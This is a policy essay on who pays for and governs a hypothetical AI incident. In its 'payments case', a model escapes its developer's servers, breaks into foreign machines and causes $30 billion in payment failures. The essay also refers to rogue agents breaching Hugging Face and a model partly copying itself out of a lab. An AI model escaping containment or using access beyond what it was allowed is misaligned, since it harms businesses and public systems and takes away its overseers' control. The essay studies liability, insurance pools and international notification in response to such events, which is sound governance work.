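Suppose the developer in the payments case also sells related models, and the Secretary's order covers them as well as the unreleased model. Hospitals and other customers lose $2 billion when the models they use shut down. If they can sue the companies that carry out the order, those companies have a reason to delay. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from damages for acts that result from complying with an order under that law.

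An AI law should give the same protection to cloud providers and the owners of computing centres, because they didn't create the danger and officials need their cooperation within hours. The developer's customers shouldn't be able to argue that it was wrong to obey the order, but they should still be able to argue that its carelessness made the order necessary. Otherwise, a company could reduce what it owes by causing an emergency serious enough for the government to intervene.

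The protection also shouldn't cover harm the model caused before the order, or carelessness in carrying the order out. If the order exempted hospitals and the developer cut them off anyway, an injured patient should be able to sue. The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, has a limit that would be useful here. It would protect some AI developers from claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their products, but not if the developer was reckless or acted with wilful misconduct.

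If protection begins only with a signed order, companies could wait for one during the first hours, when delay does the most harm. Congress could extend the protection to a company that shuts down a system on its own initiative, if it honestly and reasonably believes that the system is dangerous and tells the government immediately. Some companies might use this to escape unprofitable contracts, so a company claiming the protection should have to show a court the evidence it had when it acted.

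## Paying for losses larger than the developer can cover

Claimants who win in court may still not be paid in full. Suppose a judge finds the developer in the payments case liable for all $30 billion. The developer has only $8 billion of assets and $1 billion of insurance, so the victims could not collect the other $21 billion from it.

Even $9 billion is optimistic, because a company facing such an award would probably file for bankruptcy. That would halt the lawsuits against it. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a mortgage on a data centre, collect from those assets first, and the victims share what is left with suppliers, landlords and other unsecured creditors. Johns Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and in recent years the trust that took over its victims' claims has paid only about 5% of each claim's value.

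A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets. American courts seldom let claimants reach the parent company's money. A legislature that relies on liability therefore has to make sure somebody sets money aside before the accident, usually by requiring insurance.

### What insurers will cover

The $1 billion of insurance in the payments case is large by current standards. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, or 1% of the losses in the payments case, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Specialist AI policies usually stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The head of one AI insurer says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest developers would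 buy billions of dollars of cover if it were available.

Anthropic's IPO filing similarly warns prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But Anthropic has already had a loss that insurance did not fully cover, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

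Insurers are cautious for two main reasons. They normally rely on only a few customers having losses in the same year, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. They also can't easily check how a customer uses AI, and past claims are little help in setting a price. Allen's examples of losses from false AI output range from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case involving an airline's chatbot, to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

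Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms most American insurers use, began offering three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). This number overstates the change so far, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In October, the insurance broker Marsh told insurers that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

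Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, estimates that it accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Silent cover might not pay out after a runaway AI incident, however. Allen reports that a cyber policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions if it defines a "user" as an employee or contractor. None of the specialist products was designed for a containment failure like OpenAI's, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

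The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI risks can be insured are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That is plausible for ordinary losses, though the cyber market took about 20 years to develop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic losses as a separate problem.

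### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities and reactor suppliers wanted a limit on their liability, and private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a cap, and Congress later added a fund that all reactor owners pay into after a serious accident. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the current figures:

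1. **Insurance.** The owner of each nuclear site must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.
2. **Industry pool.** If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That raises about $15 billion.
3. **Surcharge.** A court finding that claims may exceed both layers adds up to 5% to each owner's share.
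4. **Cap.** The industry's liability for one accident ends there, at about $16.3 billion.
5. **Congress.** Lawmakers decide whether victims get more, and where the money comes from.

The act also uses channelling, a rule that directs all claims for an accident to one party, here the reactor's owner. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most legal defences, so a victim doesn't have to find out whether the utility, the builder or a valve maker was careless. American law still allows suits against suppliers, but the owner's cover pays the claims. Insurers benefit too. Every ordinary property and liability policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents, so a single accident can't produce claims under thousands of policies.

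The pool pays slowly because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the commission can ask Congress for money to cover a shortfall in the meantime, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has approved it. The owners repay these advances with interest. Once payments pass 15% of the pool, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

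If a court finds that damages may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. Congress has committed to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly, and it may tax the reactor owners to do so. This is weaker than a guarantee because a later Congress would decide what is necessary.

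No accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers had money available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and adjusters advanced living expenses to families. The insurance has a good record, but the pool is untested and might be too small for the worst accident. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, and the American cap for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

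### Proposals to copy it for AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying more of the nuclear liability rules to a defined class of "Critical AI Occurrences". Developers would pay regardless of fault, all claims would go to them, and their liability would be capped.

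GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. Its suggestions for catastrophes include a mutual insurer owned by the developers and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Allen reports that the AIUC team sketched a private insurance layer of about $500 million below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. He would put federal money above both, so that developers still lose money when an accident happens. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* favours mutual pools for particular industries, modelled on the clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855.

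Many of the people behind these proposals have an interest in seeing them adopted. AIUC sells AI insurance, and Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored Allen's paper, promotes the independent verification bodies he recommends. Their figures may still be right, but AIUC's forecast of billions in cover by 2030 deserves some caution because current limits are around $50 million.

Allen also doubts that the nuclear scheme can be copied directly. The United States has about a hundred reactors, at known sites under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. His objection is strong for a defect in a widely sold model but weaker for the payments case, in which one company was running one model internally. Only a few companies can train such models, so the list of contributors to a pool would be short.

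A pool with few members loses a larger share of its money when one of them can't pay. If the owner of one reactor can't pay, the nuclear pool loses about 1% of its money, while a pool of five AI developers would lose 20%. The company most likely to miss its payment is the one that caused the accident. The nuclear regulator can guarantee an owner's contribution and take the plant as collateral for repayment. An AI law could instead require each developer to deposit its share or get a bank to guarantee it.

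The law would also have to define which incidents trigger payments from the pool. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The drug company Merck had a similar dispute with its insurers after a cyberattack in 2017. They argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, and the $1.4 billion case was not settled until January 2024. Allen therefore wants the law to specify the type of event, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it. To cover the payments case, the definition would have to include lost income and models that nobody has sold.

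### The payments case with a pool

Suppose Congress had required five frontier developers, including the one responsible, to contribute up to $2 billion each to a pool after an accident, and that the law directs every claim to the responsible developer and covers all $30 billion of losses. The responsible developer pays its $2 billion contribution out of its $8 billion in assets, which leaves it with $6 billion.

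| Source of payment | No pool | Pool, no cap | Pool, with liability capped at insurance plus pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Responsible developer's share of the pool | – | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Four other developers' shares | – | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Responsible developer's remaining assets | $8 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| **Total paid** | **$9 billion** | **$17 billion** | **$11 billion** |
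| **Left unpaid** | **$21 billion** | **$13 billion** | **$19 billion** |

If all victims received the same share of their losses, the shop that lost $50,000 of sales would get $15,000 without a pool, about $28,300 with a pool, and about $18,300 with both a pool and a legal cap on liability. In the capped case, victims or taxpayers would bear $19 billion of the losses, while the company that caused the failure would keep $6 billion.

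Channelling would release the cloud provider and the payment companies, which had to cover the developer's shortfall under joint and several liability in the earlier division of the loss. The pool here, unlike that of a well-funded scheme, is too small to replace what they would have paid. Congress could direct claims for the first $17 billion to the developer and let victims pursue other careless companies for the rest.

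If Congress copied the nuclear limit on yearly contributions, the money would also come in too slowly. The five developers would pay in about $1.6 billion a year, and a shop that couldn't pay its staff this week would close long before the pool was full. The Treasury would need authority to advance the money within days.

### Whether liability should have a cap

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The same objection applies to AI. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would lower the chance of the payments failure by half a percentage point. It would prevent an expected

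0.005 × $30 billion = $150 million

of losses, so the public would want the developer to buy it. Without a cap, the developer stands to lose $8 billion and would save an expected $40 million, so it buys the safeguard. With the cap it stands to lose only $2 billion. The expected saving falls to $10 million, and the safeguard no longer pays for itself.

Defenders of caps reply that liability is already limited in practice. As *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* points out, a company can't pay more than it has, so bankruptcy works as a cap. A law that sets the limit well above what the company could pay, and requires insurance, gives victims more than they would otherwise get. In the payments case, victims get $2 billion more under the capped scheme than they would with no pool. Supporters of the nuclear scheme add that it gives victims an assured source of money, possibly sooner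 than ordinary lawsuits would.

A pool also gives developers a reason to care about each other's safety. In the example, the safeguard would save the four other developers an expected $40 million in total, more than it costs. If they could insist on it, they would make up for the incentive that the cap removes. There is a partial precedent in the nuclear industry, where American companies have inspected one another through a shared body since Three Mile Island, though fear of losing public support probably mattered more than the pool. AI developers would not want rivals examining their unreleased models, so independent inspectors would have to examine them instead.

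There is a strong case for protecting contributors, since no company would willingly accept an unlimited bill for a rival's mistake, but a limit on each contribution is enough to do this. Insurers are already protected by the maximum payout in every policy. Protecting either group doesn't require a law that lets the responsible developer keep its remaining $6 billion.

Without protection, that company might be unable to borrow, or might move its research to a country with weaker rules, which is the best argument for protecting it as well. Congress was trying to create a nuclear industry in the 1950s, but frontier AI developers have already raised enormous sums without such a cap, so the case for giving them one is much weaker. A cap could still be politically necessary to get the pool enacted, and even with a cap, the pool is better for victims than the present arrangement.

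American oil-spill law offers a compromise. It limits a spiller's liability for damages unless the spiller was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Under a similar law, the victims in the payments case would share $11 billion without proving fault and could then sue for the developer's other $6 billion. The developer would have a reason to obey reporting and monitoring rules, because breaking one could cost it all its assets.

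### Getting the money to victims

Raising money is only part of the task, since somebody also has to decide hundreds of thousands of claims. Three American funds did this in different ways:

| Fund | Who paid | Who decided claims | How fast | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, in operation since 1990 | Mainly oil companies, through a tax on each barrel; the fund tries to recover its payments from the spiller | A Coast Guard office | Claimants normally give the spiller 90 days to pay first; the fund may then take months | Claimants who accept payment transfer their rights over that loss to the fund |
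| September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, 2001 | Federal taxpayers | A special master whom the Attorney General appointed | The law allowed 120 days to decide a claim, but many families waited until near the 2003 deadline to file | Claimants gave up most lawsuits when they applied |
| BP's $20 billion claims facility, 2010 | BP, in instalments over more than three years | Kenneth Feinberg, whom BP and the White House agreed on | Emergency payments often within weeks; over $6 billion in 18 months | Claimants kept it if they took only emergency payments, but gave it up for a final payment |

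BP could finance its facility because it was one of the world's largest companies, and it kept paying claims after the facility closed. The developer in the payments case could not promise to do the same. Feinberg's position also caused trouble because BP paid his firm, and in 2011 a federal judge ordered him to stop describing himself as independent of the company.

Congress created the September 11 fund just 11 days after the attacks and limited the airlines' liability to their insurance at the same time. About 97% of eligible families of the dead joined, and the original fund paid roughly $7 billion. But it covered only deaths and physical injuries, and it handled only about 7,400 claims, so Feinberg, who ran this fund too, could assess each family's loss individually. If the whole $30 billion consisted of $50,000 losses by shops, there would be 600,000 claims.

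Of the three, the oil fund is the best model for raising money, because the industry pays before anyone knows which company will have the next accident. It can also pay when nobody has identified the spiller, which would help in the first days of the payments case. But the fund is small, and at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill it could pay at most $1 billion for one accident. Five developers contributing $500 million a year each would need four years to save $10 billion, so Congress would still need the power to collect from them if an accident happened sooner.

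BP's facility is the better model for the first weeks. A shop that has missed its payroll is likely to accept almost any terms, so emergency payments should not require it to give up its right to sue. The payment companies' records show each shop's normal weekly sales, so an administrator could use them to pay part of that amount at once and examine larger or more unusual claims later.

Paying every shop $15,000 in the first month would cost $9 billion, more than half of the $17 billion available without a cap. The administrator would have to decide whether to pay small shops before a bank that lost $100 million, and the bank's lawyers would object. The law should therefore set the order of payment in advance and have a court appoint the administrator, whose salary would come from the pool.

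Neither the pool nor the emergency payments would have helped Hugging Face much, because its losses were probably too small to trigger a payment from an industry pool. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to strengthen shared defences, along with a full log of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when Allen published his paper in September.

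## Incidents that cross borders

Congress could give American officials the power to stop the developer in the payments case and give American shops a fund to claim from. But payments have also failed in two other countries, whose governments would have no say over that power or the fund.

### Where national authority runs out

Suppose the developer runs its model on its own servers in the United States, the model first breaks into machines in Singapore, and payments fail in the United States, Britain and Australia. British and Australian ministers have emergency powers at home, but they can't summon an engineer in California. Singapore has the machines that show how the model spread, but may have lost no money. Surviving copies could be in any of these countries or elsewhere. The Hugging Face breach raised few of these problems, because both companies are headquartered in the United States.

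A government that wants evidence from abroad normally sends a formal request for legal assistance. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about 10 months on average to answer one. Police can get evidence preserved faster under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that all three affected countries have joined. Each member keeps a contact point on duty day and night and can ask another member to preserve computer data for at least 60 days. But the treaty is for criminal investigations, and officials may struggle to identify a crime if nobody intended the attack.

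Governments also tend to count their own citizens' losses first. Suppose each of the three countries stands to lose $10 billion, and all the computing centres that officials might close are in the United States. Closing them would cost American firms $2 billion and prevent half of the loss. For the three countries together, the threshold for closure is still a 13% chance that the threat is real. An American official who counts only American losses would want that chance to exceed

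2 / (0.5 × 10) = 40%.

At 20%, the official would leave the centres open, even though the three countries together would gain from closing them. If Britain and Australia had promised beforehand to pay two-thirds of the cost, the American threshold would fall back to 13%.

### Epidemics, nuclear accidents and air crashes

| | Epidemics | Nuclear accidents | Air crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | International Health Regulations | 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention |
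| Trigger | An outbreak meets two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to prompt travel or trade restrictions | A release that may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety | Death, serious injury, major damage to an aircraft or its disappearance |
| Who decides | The WHO's director-general declares an emergency after hearing a committee of experts | The state responsible for the facility judges whether to notify | The state where the crash occurred leads the investigation |
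| What binds | States must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event; its recommendations are only advice | States must notify "forthwith", with no fixed deadline or penalty | States must investigate and admit certain other states; safety recommendations are only advice |

The WHO's committee can't block a declaration. In July 2022, most of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, and the director-general declared one anyway. But the director-general can wait too long, as happened with Ebola in West Africa. The WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails show that senior officials worried in June that a declaration would antagonise the affected countries. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people. The head of an international AI body would face similar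 pressure if the body depended on the developer's government for information.

States adopted the nuclear convention in response to Chernobyl, five months after the accident. The Soviet government had announced the accident almost three days after the explosion, and only after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. No state gave notice under the convention in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists who pooled the measurements traced the cloud to the southern Urals and suspected the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. Russia could also have argued that the convention did not require notice, because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone. The convention requires notice only if an accident could affect another state's safety, and it leaves that judgement to the state where the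 accident happened, which has the most reason to hide it.

Under the aviation rule, the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. These states normally have 60 days to comment on the draft report and can insist that the lead state attach any disagreements to the report. But the rule can put a government in charge of investigating itself. In January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, then led the investigation. Its final report attributed the shootdown to a mistake by an air defence unit. Canadian and Ukrainian officials complained that the report did not explain the deeper causes.

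Mengesha thinks the health rules work partly because a deadline ensures everyone learns of a danger while it is still uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds standard classes of incident, so states don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. He expects AI incidents to be harder to classify. For example, a model might partly copy itself out of a laboratory without being able to improve itself, and officials would have no agreed way to say how serious that was.

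### Where the payments failure "occurred"

An aircraft crashes in one place. The payments failure has at least four possible locations:

| Place | Lead state | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, where the model escaped | United States | It would be investigating its own company and possibly its own officials |
| The first machines the model broke into | Singapore | It has little of the evidence and may have few losses |
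| The payment systems that failed | United States, Britain and Australia | Three states would lead at once |
| Machines with surviving copies | Unknown | Nobody can start |

If an aircraft crashes on the high seas, Annex 13 has the state that registered it lead the investigation. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to register each frontier model in one country, normally their own. The United States would then lead the investigation in the payments case. It could demand the logs and question the engineers within hours, and British and Australian representatives would attend. But the investigators would have to examine why the Commerce Secretary had not acted sooner, and the administration could classify their findings on that question.

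Giving the lead to the country with the largest losses would avoid that conflict of interest. However, nobody would know the losses for weeks, and the lead country would still need American help to get the evidence.

The response to the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 is a good precedent for a joint team. A missile destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, and Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 of the 298 people on board. Police and prosecutors from several countries took three weeks to form a joint team for the criminal inquiry. In the payments case, servers could have overwritten many of the logs in that time.

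The most workable rule would therefore have the developer's state secure the logs and a copy of the model in the first hours, because nobody else can, and then have a joint team investigate under a leader from another affected state. The United States would have to accept this rule before an incident, because afterwards it would know whether the findings were likely to embarrass it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

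In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). It made the proposal during trade negotiations, where the two sides also held their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

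Xinhua's announcement did not specify what would trigger a notice, how quickly a government would have to send it or who would receive it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives three analysts' views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

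Triolo's trigger would have covered an intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, but it could also produce a great many notices. Chan's trigger would produce few notices, but some would arrive after the damage. The governments could use both, sending routine notices to technical staff and urgent ones to a duty officer. Agreeing on this before an incident matters. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avert a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the danger point was.

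Both governments also need information to report, and Triolo argues that each must first require its own companies to disclose serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin's main objection to the channel, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, is that leading AI companies in neither country now supply the information it would carry. No American federal law specifically requires American companies to do so. China has stronger regulators, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety. The American government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

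On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming talks would advance the dialogue, including an exchange on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the main AI result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military decision (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times'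 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the governments had set the next AI dialogue for November 27, again within the trade talks.

One clear benefit of that setting is that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the first dialogue, already meet regularly. But the setting also exposes the channel to every trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Military hotlines have failed for similar reasons. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more dependable if technicians on both sides tested it every week, whatever the state of the trade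 talks.

### The United Nations, the AI institutes and the EU

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists several bodies that could take part in an international response. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments met in Geneva that month for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither could run an emergency response. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated purposes include safe AI development, but it has yet to show what it would do in a crisis.

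National AI institutes have more of the necessary skills. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and have tested AI agents together. Their staff could help work out whether two countries were dealing with the same model. But the network has no power to demand evidence, and China is not a member.

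The EU has the most practical arrangements, though it built them for cyberattacks in general. Companies in critical sectors must give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, and governments inform other affected member states. The EU-CyCLONe network connects the national officials who manage cyber crises. Since 2025, member states have also been able to request help from a reserve of private security firms, and the EU's cybersecurity agency can review a major incident afterwards. These measures depend on the damage, not its cause, so officials in the payments case could use them before anyone suspected an AI model. They would help little in getting evidence from a developer outside the EU.

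### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will. It sets three conditions:

1. States settle the scope, the main duties and the wording in advance, along with a general approach to compliance.
2. The agreement has separate parts, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis and amend them later.
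3. Existing national and international bodies are ready to monitor and enforce it, with new ones if necessary.

Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a draft years before other countries were ready to agree. This supports drafting early, but the amendment did not take effect until 2019, and an AI emergency may last only days. The nuclear convention is a better precedent. States could negotiate it within five months of Chernobyl partly because IAEA experts had already written guidelines on what to report.

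Chatham House also proposes that governments set up back-channels and use institutions that can act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. This would help in the payments case. The network of AI institutes could host rapid-response teams from allied countries. Such teams are realistic because allies already share intelligence, but they could not search machines in China for copies of a model.

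The proposal gets states to start drafting by postponing the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs and how much sovereignty each state gives up. Those same questions would delay a decision in the payments case. Britain and Australia's promise to pay two-thirds of the cost of closure is most useful if American officials know about it at hour 1. Governments that can't agree on a full treaty could at least agree on that cost-sharing formula, a list of contact points and a shared test for reconnecting the payment systems.

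A binding treaty is unlikely for now because President Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted by VOA). American officials could still work on a draft that would take effect only if a later government signed it.

### How prepared 24 countries are

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report also compares how well prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones, using public information up to August 31, 2026. The team rated each country on 22 indicators across six areas:

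- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability, including for agents and open models
- international coordination and help for countries with fewer resources

The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries reached that level for monitoring risks and 14 for taking part in international bodies. Only about 40% did so for emergency response and recovery, seven for cross-border notification and joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments are therefore twice as likely to have established a place in international meetings as a routine for warning one another. If an incident struck three of the 24 countries at random, the chance that all three had stable notification arrangements would be

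(7 × 6 × 5) / (24 × 23 × 22) = 1.7%.

The real chance is probably higher, since an incident may be more likely to affect rich countries, which are generally better prepared.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Published plans don't show whether anyone would answer an emergency call, and a government with a secret but well-rehearsed plan could score badly. Chinese institutions wrote most of the report for the World Internet Conference, with contributions from Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The report warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Its finding that international notification is weak is still credible, because it doesn't favour any particular government and is consistent with how slowly news of the Medicare breach spread.

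### Will states report their own incidents?

Realists, who expect states to put their own power and security first, doubt that any notification system will work when it matters. A government that admits an incident reveals something about its technology, invites claims for compensation and gives its rivals an argument for restrictions. The United States and China are also competing to build the best models, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to an alert system. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

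Past nuclear accidents and epidemics show that secrecy often fails, and a government has less to gain from hiding an incident if it expects to be exposed. Radiation detectors in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union announced it. In late 2002 and early 2003, China hid the extent of the SARS outbreak, and states then rewrote the International Health Regulations so that the WHO could act on unofficial reports. The WHO can now ask a government about a rumour and expect a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share the information it has with other countries.

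The reply is weaker for AI, because investigators can use the wind to trace fallout to a region, whereas an attack can pass through servers in several countries. Hugging Face knew it had faced an autonomous agent but could not tell whose. An international body could help trace such attacks by collecting and comparing logs from victims and cloud providers. It would also have to protect governments that report honestly. Within days of South Africa announcing the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region, and the next government to find a dangerous variant will consider that when deciding whether to report it.

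States have a stronger reason to report an incident when it could otherwise be mistaken for an attack. If an American model disrupted Chinese power stations, Beijing might assume that the US government had ordered it. A prompt warning would give China a reason to wait before retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union followed this reasoning in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately about accidents that might risk a nuclear detonation. States have less reason to report incidents that are embarrassing but less dangerous, so many near misses will probably not be reported through the channel.

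### When one state owes another compensation

Under international law, a state is normally responsible for what a private company does only if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the government later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise, the injured state has to show that the government itself broke a duty, usually by failing to take reasonable steps against a danger it knew about.

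Two old cases support such a duty. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage in Washington State from the fumes of a privately owned smelter, although it had agreed beforehand to let the tribunal decide. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court did not determine who had laid them.

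In the payments case, the United States would probably owe nothing for the first hours, when its officials did not know that the model had escaped. Suppose Congress has given the Secretary power to close the computing centres, and the Secretary learns at hour 6 of a 20% risk and refuses. Closure would by then prevent 40% of the loss, so the threshold is about 17% if the Secretary counts all three countries' losses and 50% if only American losses count. A duty to protect other states would make little sense if a government could ignore their losses, so Britain and Australia would have a reasonable argument. They could claim at most the part that closure would have prevented:

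0.4 × $20 billion = $8 billion.

The claimants might still lose. The United States and Britain have both questioned whether international law imposes a general duty of this kind for cyber operations, which would be awkward for Britain as a claimant. France, Germany and Japan accept that such a duty exists. The United States also withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the claimants could bring the case only if another treaty gave the court jurisdiction or the United States agreed.

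A treaty can remove the need to prove fault. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object pays for any damage the object does on the ground, even if a private company owns it. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million, without accepting liability. Few governments with large AI industries would accept the same rule for an AI incident that caused $20 billion in losses.

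A shared fund is more plausible, because the United States already belongs to one for nuclear accidents. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, the country with the damaged plant provides the first layer of compensation and the other members add to it. The treaty reserves half of the members' contributions for victims outside that country. An AI version could apply the same rule to payments from an industry pool, so British and Australian shops would not have to wait for every American claimant to be paid first.
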